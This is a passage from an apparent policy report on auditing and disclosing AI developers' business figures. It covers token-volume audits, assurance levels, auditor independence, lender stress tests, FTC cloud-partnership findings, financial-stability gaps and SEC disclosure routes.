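Next, the two sides agree on the **scope**, meaning the products, dates and records the audit covers. This matters for developers like Anthropic because the cloud companies that sell their models may hold some of the records. If the developer refused to let the auditor see records for those sales, the auditor should generally decline to give an opinion. Under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), auditors should normally not even accept a job if they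 can see in advance that the client's restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

The auditor then tests the **controls**, the routines that keep the data accurate. Examples include an alarm that goes off when a server stops sending logs, and limits on who can edit the logs. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, explains that an auditor who reports on financial controls must test them directly, because finding no errors in the accounts doesn't prove that the controls work (CAQ, 2019). The same reasoning applies to token logs, because a request that a server never recorded leaves no entry for the auditor to find.

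Auditors could test the logging directly by stopping it on a trial server and seeing whether the alarm goes off. They could also send 1,000 prompts of known length from ordinary accounts and look for them in the logs. The PCAOB treats what auditors observe themselves as more persuasive than what they learn indirectly, and evidence from independent outside sources as stronger than evidence from inside the company.

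After checking the controls, the auditor must sample in both directions. Tracing log entries back to real accounts can expose recorded use that never happened, and matching customers' own records to the log can expose use that the company failed to count. If the auditor checks 300 random entries and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all entries are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 entries with no errors. Since one agent's task can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions, the auditor should give large requests a higher chance of selection.

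In **reconciliation**, the auditor compares the total with a separate record of the same activity, and then reaches a **conclusion**. A clean opinion means the figure follows the criteria in all material respects. A qualified opinion means it does so except for a specific problem, and an adverse opinion means the figure is materially wrong. An auditor who couldn't get enough evidence gives no opinion and explains why.

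### Ten trillion tokens in the logs

Suppose a company's logs show 10 trillion tokens for the quarter, but its invoices cover only 9.2 trillion. The company offers three explanations:

| | Trillion tokens | How the auditor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 10.00 | Tests of controls and sampling |
| Free use | −0.50 | Match the requests to accounts with no paid plan |
| Internal use | −0.20 | Match the requests to staff accounts and internal systems |
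| Retries after errors | −0.05 | Find the original request for each retry |
| Tokens that should be on invoices | 9.25 | |
| Tokens on invoices | 9.20 | Confirm a sample with customers and cloud companies |
| Unexplained | 0.05 | |

The unexplained part is 0.5% of the logged total. Before investigating it, the auditor should check the 0.75 trillion tokens that the company has explained, because an error in one of those figures could easily create the gap or hide a bigger one. For example, if there were twice as many retries as the company thought, the gap would disappear.

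The auditor then breaks down the remaining gap by day, product, customer and sales channel. A gap on a single day suggests a billing failure, while one in a single cloud marketplace suggests a late statement from the cloud company. A gap spread evenly over the quarter might come from how the billing system rounds small requests. The missing 0.05 trillion tokens also equal about 11 hours of average use, so the company may not have billed yet for the last evening of September. If so, the tokens should appear on October's invoices.

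This breakdown can also reveal errors that cancel out. The logs might count 0.40 trillion tokens twice and omit another 0.35 trillion, which would leave the same gap of 0.05 trillion and make the total look almost right despite large counting errors.

If customers used the missing tokens, the company failed to charge for them. With revenue of $40 million for the quarter, the uncharged amount would be about $217,000, and the financial auditor should know about it. If customers did not use the tokens, the logs overstate use.

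If the auditor still can't explain the gap, they would probably record it, add it to any other uncorrected errors and give a clean opinion, because half a percent would rarely change an investor's decision. But a gap this small can matter when use has barely changed since the previous quarter. Under the definition above, which leaves out internal use and retries, the company's total is 9.75 trillion tokens, or 9.70 trillion without the unexplained ones. If the previous quarter's total was 9.72 trillion, the gap determines whether use grew or shrank, and the auditor would have to keep looking or qualify the opinion.

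A company that published a figure of 10 trillion tokens under this definition would overstate its volume by 0.25 trillion, or about 2.6%, which is five times the unexplained gap.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is an independent professional's stated conclusion that information meets set criteria. It comes in two strengths:

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
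| Name under US rules | Examination | Review |
| Typical work on a token count | Test controls, sample logs, confirm use with customers | Question staff, and compare tokens with revenue and computing |
| What the auditor concludes, in effect | The count follows the definition | Nothing we saw suggests that the count is materially wrong |

Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Limited assurance is cheaper and can still catch large errors. For example, if token volume rose 40% while revenue and chip-hours hardly changed, the auditor would have to investigate. But an auditor who only compared totals could easily fail to notice that a company had inflated its volume by 3%.

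Readers may not notice the difference between a review and an examination, because both reports come from an auditor and both sound favorable. CAQ (2022) points out that an examination gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit, so investors are less likely to misunderstand it than a review. Figures that investors use to value a company should therefore have reasonable assurance. Limited assurance seems good enough for a metric's first year, if the company states the level next to the number.

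An ordinary financial audit doesn't set standards for the operating metrics printed beside the accounts or verify those metrics. Under PCAOB (2017) rules, the auditor has to read the rest of the document and look for material conflicts with the financial statements, but doesn't have to check whether the other information is true. If a company claimed that its paid use had tripled at steady prices while its revenue fell, the auditor should ask questions. If it reported 10 trillion tokens when the true number was 9 trillion, the accounts might not conflict with the claim. A company that wants assurance on its metrics has to commission it separately, which US attestation rules allow.

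### The frontier AI auditing proposal

The most detailed plan for auditing AI developers concerns safety. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January, propose that outside experts verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices, using confidential information from inside the company. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

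| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, written statements from the company, and some confidential documents | Yes, after early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Also samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocates computing, and interviews with staff across the company | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
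| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the inner workings of all models and detailed computing accounts, with authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect active attempts at deception | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They warn that audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud.

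The plan covers misuse of AI, unintended behavior, information security and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. It doesn't cover revenue or token volume, but auditing them would require much of the same evidence. The computing records that an AAL-2 auditor uses to look for undisclosed training runs would also show how much capacity serves customers. A developer could save some money by letting a safety auditor and a metrics auditor use the same secure system.

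Brundage and colleagues' warnings about partial audits apply to business metrics too. A safety auditor might examine a company's best-behaved model and miss a riskier one that only staff can use. A metrics auditor might check the logs for paying customers, where billing keeps the records accurate, and miss errors in the logs for the free chatbot. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If a company replaces its token-counting system, the auditor's finding that the system works should lapse, though a correct count for last quarter remains correct.

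The four levels are less useful for business metrics. Safety auditors have trouble reaching high assurance partly because nobody outside the company has a record of how a model would behave in every situation. An auditor could probably give reasonable assurance on the number of paid tokens now, because customers and cloud companies hold matching records. Auditing training goals is more like auditing safety, because the company holds almost all the evidence.

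### The auditors promised for December 2026

In early December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

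The promises carry out an accord the companies signed with the White House in September. They are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies may also hire them a month before the minimum standards are in place. The auditors can spend January learning how the systems work, but they will have little to audit against until the companies write down what their controls must achieve.

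Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer that chose a friendly auditor and a narrow assignment would keep its promise as fully as one that hired a demanding auditor. Schellman sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does have this gap. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from another audit firm, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by less careful ones.

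The announcement does not cover revenue, users or tokens. A company could still ask its new auditor to examine some operating metrics, but an expert in model safety may not be the right person to check invoices.

### Who pays the auditor

The company being audited normally pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting it. This problem could be worse in AI than in accounting because there are few frontier developers. A specialist firm with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left. A large accounting firm would depend less on any one developer's fee, but it might also advise the developer or use its models.

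Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, and that standard contract terms make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a waiting period for people moving between jobs at auditors and developers, and want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. This would be fairly easy to run with so few developers, though each new auditor would need time to learn a company's systems.

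Until then, the board's audit committee, not the managers whose figures are under review, should choose the auditor. The committee should publish the fee and appoint the auditor for several years, so that the auditor doesn't lose the job over one unwelcome finding. It should also promise to announce any dismissal or resignation, because the Form 8-K rule on changes of auditor doesn't cover a separate auditor for operating metrics.

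The auditor must not have designed the system under review. A firm that wrote a company's token definition and built its counting software would be checking its own work. An internal audit team could do part of the preparation and test the controls all year. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, stresses that such a team should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. He also warns that managers can capture it, so it can't replace an outside auditor.

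### Who oversees auditors

Auditors who compete on price may do too little work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants see this danger in "fast and easy" SOC reports, a common type of report on a service company's controls. Customers can't easily tell a careful report from a careless one, so the cheaper firm tends to win the business.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for financial audits of listed companies, inspects audit firms and can punish bad work. Nobody has the same powers over AI safety auditors, many of which are not accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a similar nonprofit for AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

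Before this new body is set up, a developer can have its operating metrics examined under the existing attestation rules by an accounting firm that already answers to the PCAOB. The PCAOB's inspections concentrate on financial audits, so the examination would get weaker oversight than an audit of the annual accounts, but the firm would still have to follow established rules on evidence and independence.

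The accounting firm would also need people who understand AI systems. PCAOB rules let the firm bring in specialists, as long as the auditor in charge knows enough to set their objectives and judge their work. That would include knowing the difference between cached tokens and reasoning tokens.

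## How investors and regulators use the figures

Even an audited figure has no effect until someone uses it in a decision. A lender, for example, has to find out what a developer owes for computing next year, work out whether the developer could still repay a loan if sales were lower than expected, and compare the answer with its own limits. If the lender then refuses the loan or charges more for it, the developer has a reason to change its plans.

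This chain often breaks because the figure is missing, undefined or late. Anthropic, for example, first published a total for its computing commitments only 16 days before its shares were priced. Some readers also have no decision to make, because index funds buy shares by formula. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026). Much of the money in AI shares therefore follows the index, whatever the companies disclose.

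### A stress test with revenue 20% below plan

A stress test estimates how a company would cope with a specific piece of bad news. For example, an imaginary developer, Tamarack, owes a fixed amount for computing, however much it uses. An investor has promised it $5 billion this year, but only if revenue reaches 90% of plan. For simplicity, Tamarack receives and pays everything in cash within the year.

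| Billions of dollars | Plan | Revenue 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Cloud partners' cut (8%) | −4.0 | −3.2 |
| Compute | −30.0 | −30.0 |
| Staff and other costs | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| **Operating result** | **6.0** | **−3.2** |
| Debt repayment | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Investor's money | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Cash at the start of the year | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| **Cash at the end of the year** | **20.0** | **5.8** |

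A shareholder would notice that losing a fifth of revenue turns a $6 billion profit into a $3.2 billion loss. A lender would look at the last line, and would turn Tamarack down if its policy is to refuse any company whose cash would fall below $8 billion in this test.

Now suppose that Tamarack leaves out one figure, and the lender makes a reasonable guess:

| Missing figure | Lender's guess | Cash at year end | Decision |
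|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Tamarack can cancel computing | Compute costs fall 20%, like revenue | $11.8 billion | Lend |
| Condition on the investor's money | The $5 billion arrives anyway | $10.8 billion | Lend |
| Partners' cut | Tamarack keeps all its revenue | $9.0 billion | Lend |
| Debt due this year | None | $8.8 billion | Lend |
| Computing payments by year | The five-year total of $175 billion, spread evenly | $0.8 billion | Refuse |

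Four of the five guesses reverse the decision. The fifth leads to the right decision but makes Tamarack look nearly bankrupt. Errors can also cancel out, so a lender that made both the second and the fifth guess would arrive at exactly $5.8 billion and not know that either guess was wrong.

Some figures help investors judge how likely a bad year is more than how bad it would be. If customers have committed to spend $15 billion of a company's $50 billion in annual revenue whatever happens, total revenue falls 20% only if the other $35 billion falls by about 29%. Without those commitments, a 20% drop in customer spending would be enough.

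Token volume would help explain the shortfall. If customers used Tamarack's models less, some of its machines would be idle, and it might rent them out. Suppose half its computing serves customers and a fifth of that half is idle. This idle capacity costs $3 billion, so renting it out at half that cost would bring in $1.5 billion. But if Tamarack had cut its prices, the machines could be as busy as before, with none to rent out. Price cuts are a realistic worry. Kahn notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company may have to reduce token prices.

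A one-year test can also make a company look financially stronger than it is. If Tamarack's computing bill rises to $35 billion in the second year and revenue stays at $40 billion, the company loses $8.2 billion and runs out of cash in less than nine months.

An outsider could fill in most of this table for Anthropic, but not the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, which the company blacked out. For OpenAI, they would have to rely on leaked accounts for 2025. Unlike someone buying a few shares, a bank negotiating a loan can demand the missing figures in private.

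### Does better information make capital cheaper?

The cost of capital is the return that investors require before they hand over their money. Supporters of disclosure often argue that it lowers this cost, because investors pay less for something they can't judge. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a simple formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × standard deviation)

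The standard deviation measures how widely the possible results spread around the average. Suppose an investor with a risk aversion of 0.5 expects to receive $100 million next year, with a standard deviation of $40 million. The investment is worth 100 − (0.5 × 40), or $80 million, to that investor, so the company has to offer a return of 25%. If better disclosure halves the standard deviation, the value rises to $90 million and the required return falls to 11%.

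Disclosure reduces only the uncertainty that comes from investors not knowing facts about the company. Investors could learn what Tamarack owes from a full list of its contracts, but not whether a competitor will release a better model in March. Disclosure can also reveal bad news, which lowers the return investors expect.

In Tomei and colleagues' model, poor information can make some investors more risk-averse and others less so, which weakens the usual claim for disclosure. With the example above and the paper's illustrative settings, poor information would lower the value to $67 million for cautious investors and raise it to $88 million for enthusiastic ones. Full information would bring both to $80 million. Disclosure would therefore make capital cheaper for a company that investors distrust and more expensive for one they are excited about. The paper plots both cases but doesn't estimate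 which applies to AI.

Shareholders may be too optimistic about a developer while lenders are too wary of it. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, observes that share prices have run far ahead of prices in debt markets. If both groups are wrong in this way, better figures could lower a developer's share price and its borrowing costs together. AI stocks fell after October's correction to OpenAI's revenue, which suggests that the effect on share prices is plausible. An executive who owns a lot of shares might then prefer vague disclosure, even if the company as a whole would gain from openness.

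### Governance through markets

Tomei and colleagues' larger argument is that markets can push companies toward safer behavior through four channels, all of which need standardized disclosure.

Insurers charge more for greater risks, so customers have a reason to reduce them. In the paper's example, commercial property owners facing higher premiums installed new roofs. AI is harder to insure because many businesses rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If one faulty update to a shared model would cause all the losses, it might pay nothing for 99 years and $1 billion in the hundredth. The average annual payout is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the $1 billion loss. An insurer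 therefore needs to know which model each customer uses, as well as how often that model fails.

Audits let buyers and investors trust what a company tells them. After criticism of its security during the pandemic, the video-calling company Zoom hired outside firms to examine its systems and introduced stronger encryption.

Procurement gives large customers power over suppliers. NASA's strict requirements for the Apollo program raised standards among its contractors, and the US military, with a yearly budget of $916 billion, has similar influence today. Tomei and colleagues warn that such requirements can also shut out small companies. A buyer who insists on better disclosure may also lose out to other customers, because in 2026 customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply.

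Investors carry out due diligence on a company before they put money in, which rewards companies that can show they manage their risks. In the paper's example, however, investors pressed BP to disclose more about its risks after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had cut its market value by $105 billion. At both BP and Zoom, the market responded after the problem had become public. The property and Apollo cases are better evidence that markets can prevent harm, because insurers and NASA made their demands beforehand.

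Tomei and colleagues propose several disclosures, including a developer's quarterly compute spending on each stage of training, on safety work and on running its models. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society. Their formula counts the investor's own returns, so it can miss harm to other people, as the investor test of materiality does. They worry about "safety washing", in which companies publish flattering but inconsistent measures, as many did with environmental reporting. They want lighter requirements for startups, citing research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs turned a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss.

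One of their estimates is too hopeful. They calculate that 1% of the money in hedge funds, private equity, sovereign wealth funds and US pensions is about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023. They concede that the sums aren't comparable. A pension fund that buys shares in a safer developer is investing rather than making a grant, and if it buys the shares from another shareholder, the developer receives nothing.

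### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

Unlike most investors, regulators can order a company to answer questions. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used the same power to conduct studies that it later used for companion chatbots. The orders covered the agreements and the reasons for them, their practical effects, the companies' analysis of competition, the market for computing and other inputs, and anything the companies had told other governments. The companies sent answers until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

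The staff found that the cloud companies had received large stakes in the developers and rights to a share of their revenue. They also had varying degrees of consultation rights, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, which the report calls "circular spending". In return, the developers got discounted computing, and the cloud companies gained access to intellectual property and to financial and performance data.

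That data included developers' customer usage and revenue numbers. Outsiders were asking for such figures, and the developers' partners, which also sell competing models, already had some of them. A developer that gives its usage totals to one competitor can hardly argue that they must stay secret from all competitors, though it can still argue that the partner is bound by a contract and the others aren't.

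The staff thought the partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing and skilled workers, make it harder to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies an unfair view of their rivals. They made no finding that anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was more definite, saying in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in".

A competition agency could test whether a developer is locked in to its cloud provider by comparing what the developer would save by switching with what it would cost to leave. Suppose another provider would save the developer $2 billion a year over the three years left on its current contract, or $6 billion in total. If leaving would cost $10 billion, the developer will stay even if it is unhappy with the service. An agency that doesn't know the cost of leaving might wrongly conclude that the developer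 stays because it prefers its current provider.

The FTC could publish only part of what it learned, because the confidentiality rule that limits the chatbot inquiry also applied here. It had only three partnerships to combine or anonymize, so it had to leave out a lot. The summary describes terms in general, with a warning that each may not apply to every partnership. The report's table of investments uses sums that were already public: $13.75 billion for Microsoft, $8 billion for Amazon and $2.55 billion for Google.

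Less than two years later, Anthropic's S-1 named Amazon and Google and gave its minimum spending with each. Ordinary securities law had made public the kind of detail that the FTC's compulsory study had to keep general. The FTC saw more, including internal documents about strategy, but readers of the S-1 could use the figures in their own calculations.

### What central banks can't see

In 2026, financial regulators repeatedly complained that they couldn't tell who would lose money if AI companies were unable to pay their debts, or whether those losses would spread.

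Part of the trouble is how companies borrow. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements fund a rising share of AI construction. Typically, a separate company borrows to build a data center, and a large cloud company promises to rent it. In March the BIS called this "shadow borrowing", because the rent works much like a debt payment but most of the debt stays off the cloud company's books. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* says the terms of such leases and of circular deals are "typically poorly disclosed", and warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

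Adding up the published totals can count the same money more than once, and it doesn't show who would bear a loss. Suppose a developer promises a cloud company $10 billion. The cloud company promises $8 billion in rent to the owner of a data center, who has borrowed $7 billion from an investment fund. The three promises total $25 billion, but all of them may depend on the developer's $10 billion. If the developer stops paying, the cloud company bears the loss unless it can end the lease, in which case the fund may bear it. A regulator needs to see the lease and any guarantees to know who is exposed.

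Many of the lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. In its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, used its members' data to identify about $220 billion of bank credit lines to these funds. Commercial estimates are more than twice as high. The report covers private credit in general, not AI, but with estimates this far apart, authorities are unlikely to know how much of the banks' lending paid for data centers. The FSB attributes the uncertainty partly to the lack of a common definition of private credit. AI developers similarly lack common definitions of tokens and users.

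Central banks can still run broad stress tests. In July the Bank of England modeled a collapse in AI share prices in which the US stock market fell 45% over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay over safe borrowers rose by 3.5 percentage points. In the model, UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points, about half of it because of the higher borrowing costs. British banks had already passed tests at least as severe, but a test built on market-wide prices can't show which fund or insurer would fail first. The Bank noted that off-balance-sheet financing makes it harder to identify "where risk ultimately sits".

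By November the Bank of England had a wider estimate that counted leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities as well as debt. It put the potential exposure of the largest cloud and technology companies, often called hyperscalers, at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that the Bank expected these companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. At that pace, yearly reports to regulators would soon be out of date.

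Lenders make the same complaint in International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026), which describes creditors demanding clarity about the links between the banks, insurers, funds and project companies behind the spending. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but this judgment is hard to check without the missing contracts. The most useful improvement would probably be a confidential register of large AI leases, loans and guarantees. Each data center would have the same identifier in every lender's report, so that regulators could spot assets pledged twice.

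### Chatbots, power lines and economic growth

A consumer protection agency can use figures on how much time people spend with an AI product to decide where to investigate. The FTC's companion chatbot inquiry asked for these figures by age group. If the heaviest 5% of teenage users went from two hours a day to four in the month after an update, the agency would have a good reason to request the company's records about that update, though it would not yet have proof of harm.

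Electricity grid planners need to know how much power a site will draw at its peak, and from what date. A chatbot that uses 263 GWh a year draws 30 megawatts on average, but planners have to build for the peak, which could be much higher. They also need to know which projects developers intend to build. If a developer asks three utilities for 500 megawatts each but intends to build only one site, planners who add up the requests will prepare for 1,000 megawatts that nobody will use, and other customers may end up paying for the equipment. The developer could prevent this by telling each utility, in confidence, about its other applications.

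Statisticians need prices and volumes to measure economic growth. Suppose businesses spend 40% more on AI in a year in which the price of the same work halves. They get 2.8 times as much work done, a rise of 180%, but a statistics office that knew only the spending might record growth of 40%. List prices are public, but large customers get discounts, and token prices don't show how much better the answers have become. The office would need the average price paid and the volume for each kind of token, along with a fixed set of tasks to track quality.

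### Who needs which figure

The table shows what each user could find in early December 2026.

| User | Decision | Figure needed | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Whether the share price is fair | Computing payments by year, and the cost of leaving contracts | Partly for Anthropic; no for OpenAI |
| Lender | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Debt due, cash, and conditions on promised funding | Partly in public; a large lender can ask privately |
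| Insurer | What to charge, and how much to cover | Failures and losses for each model, and which customers share it | Mostly no |
| Competition agency | Whether to investigate a partnership | Sales, payments and exit costs for each partner | Partly in public; the FTC can order the rest |
| Central bank | Whether to warn lenders or make banks hold more capital | Each lender's exposure, including leases and guarantees | No, only estimates |
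| Consumer agency | Whether to investigate a product | Time spent by the heaviest users, by age | Not in public; the FTC can order it |
| Grid planner | Whether to build a line or power station | Peak demand and start date for each site, without duplicates | Partly, from developers' applications |
| Statistics office | How much of the growth in AI spending is real | Prices paid and volumes by kind of token | List prices only |

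## Legal routes to required disclosure

Some of the missing figures could become public without any new law. Others, such as OpenAI's accounts, probably need an act of Congress unless the company lists its shares. The main routes are:

| Route | Who has to act | Listed companies reached | Private companies reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a company's S-1 | SEC staff | One at a time | Only those about to list |
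| Guidance on existing items | SEC staff or commissioners | All | None |
| New AI items in the 8-K and 10-K | SEC commissioners | All | None |
| Rules for the AI industry | SEC commissioners | AI developers | None |
| A duty on large private companies | Mostly Congress | Already covered | The largest |

### Comments on an S-1

SEC staff generally review every IPO filing and send the company questions, which it must answer before the offering can go ahead. A company that wants to sell shares by a certain date has a strong reason to cooperate.

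Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, examined the letters that SEC staff sent to SpaceX. The first contained 56 comments, compared with an average of 22 in a recent sample of 50 IPOs, and three more rounds followed. Staff repeatedly asked why SpaceX did not present monthly active users and other operating metrics. SpaceX changed its discussion of monthly users and its disclosures about the useful lives of its equipment. Staff can therefore obtain operating information from a company even when no item in Form S-1 specifically requires it.

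Each company negotiates its own answers under this route, so it produces no common definitions. The letters also come out too late for buyers in the offering, because the SEC keeps them confidential for at least 20 business days after the registration takes effect. SpaceX's appeared 31 days after its IPO. Anthropic's can't appear before mid-December 2026. They may show whether SEC staff asked for the token and capacity figures that Strauss and O'Reilly wanted.

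Outsiders can complain during an SEC review, but they can't make staff act. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's offering over "troubling gaps" in its books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*, but the offering went ahead. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that one investor group was waiting for the SEC staff's letters to learn whether they had asked about impairment testing, which checks whether assets have lost value.

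Staff must also review every listed company's reports at least once every three years, so they will have other chances to question Anthropic.

### Guidance on existing items

Regulation S-K is the SEC's list of what filings must cover outside the financial statements. Several of its items already fit AI developers well, and the SEC could publish guidance on how to apply them:

| Item | Existing subject | What guidance could ask AI developers to cover |
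|---|---|---|
| 101 | The business | How the company makes money, and which suppliers it relies on |
| 103 | Legal proceedings | The number of works at issue in large copyright cases |
| 105 | Risk factors | Conditions attached to promised funding |
| 303 | Management's discussion of results | Computing payments by year, and token volume |
| 404 | Related parties | Dealings with suppliers that are also large shareholders |
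| 601 | Exhibits, including material contracts | The main cloud agreements |

Item 303 is probably the most useful rule. When revenue changes materially, it requires a company to describe how much of the change came from prices, volume or new products. A developer that sells tokens would struggle to do this well without token volume. Anthropic's estimate of how much price cuts slowed its third-quarter growth is the sort of figure the item requires, and regulators could issue guidance asking for the matching volume.

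The SEC also issued guidance on operating metrics in 2020. A company that publishes such a metric should define it, explain how it is calculated and why it is useful, and disclose any important change in method, which would seem to include a new tokenizer.

Strauss and colleagues would add internal warning signs that would prompt a company's lawyers to consider a filing, but not automatically require one. These include unusual movements in daily users, time spent, loan losses or harmful outputs; a change in what an AI system optimizes for; and a large loss of computing capacity.

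Guidance can influence filings, but it isn't binding and can't change the disclosure items. Amazon and Google would still fall outside Item 404 because their Anthropic shares carry no votes, and Alphabet could still treat its AI models as immaterial.

Securities lawsuits have a similar limit. They penalize companies for misleading statements, including half-truths, so a company can reduce its risk by saying less. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of US securities class actions over such statements about AI, which rose from 7 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, with another 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote.

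### New items modeled on the cybersecurity rule

A cybersecurity rule that the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to report a material cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must also describe in its annual 10-K how it manages cyber risks and who oversees them.

Strauss and colleagues want the same pair of requirements for AI. The 8-K item would apply when an AI system materially affected the business, for example by mispricing loans, however small the technical change behind it. The 10-K section would cover how the company uses and tests AI, who is accountable for it, and where it relies on a single cloud provider, model supplier or data source. Standard machine-readable tags would help analysts compare companies.

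They report that the cyber rule "seems to have worked" and that companies now disclose incidents faster and more comparably. Their only source is the rule itself, which the SEC wrote before any company had reported under it. Some companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they hadn't found to be material, and in 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to report those elsewhere. An AI item could lead to the same cautious filings.

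The 10-K section would reveal more than the 8-K item about how AI businesses run. A gradual rise in ads per hour or electricity use is not an incident, so it would never trigger an 8-K. An AI failure would also rarely be big enough to be material to a very large company. Of the 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that Strauss and colleagues collected over almost three years, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together filed 56, or 0.7%.

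The cybersecurity disclosure rule also took years. SEC staff published their first guidance in 2011, the commissioners issued a statement in 2018, and the binding rule came in 2023.

### Rules for one industry

The new items would tell investors how companies manage AI, but they wouldn't set a common definition of token volume. The SEC could set one with an industry rule like those it has for oil and gas, banking and mining. The mining rule requires a qualified expert to support a company's estimates of its mineral reserves, and the SEC could require similar support for technical figures such as computing capacity.

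This route would make the figures comparable, and developers could not avoid it by keeping a number out of the chief executive's reports. But the SEC would have to decide who counts as an AI developer. If the rule applied only where AI was material to the whole company, it might not cover Alphabet and Amazon. A fixed spending threshold would prevent this. For example, the rule could cover every listed company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing for its own general-purpose models.

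### When a private company has to register

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act makes some private companies file public reports even if they never sell shares on an exchange. Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, traces how Congress changed the test. It originally covered companies with more than $1 million in assets and at least 500 shareholders. Since the JOBS Act of 2012, a law meant to help young companies raise money, it has worked as follows:

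1. Check whether the company has more than $10 million in assets at the end of its financial year. Every frontier developer does.
2. Count the holders of record for each class of shares. These are the names on the company's own list of shareholders.
3. Leave out employees who received their shares as pay, in most cases.
4. Count each organization on the list as one holder. This includes special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), which pool many people's money to buy shares in one company.
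5. If at least 2,000 holders remain, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors, the company must register. Accredited investors are mostly institutions and people with high incomes or wealth.

An imaginary developer, Hawthorn, has one class of shares and 13,410 real investors:

| Investors | Real number | Holders that count | Non-accredited holders that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees paid in shares | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
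| People who invested through 40 SPVs | 8,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Funds and wealthy people who invested directly | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| Early backers who are not accredited | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **13,410** | **450** | **60** |

Hawthorn is far below both limits and can stay private. It could add 1,000 more SPVs with 200 investors each, or 200,000 more people, and still have only 1,450 holders.

Before 2012, employees' shares counted toward the registration limit of 500 holders, so Hawthorn would have had 5,450 holders and been required to register. Strauss and colleagues note that growing numbers of shareholders pushed Google and Facebook toward going public under the old rule.

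### Proposals to reach private companies

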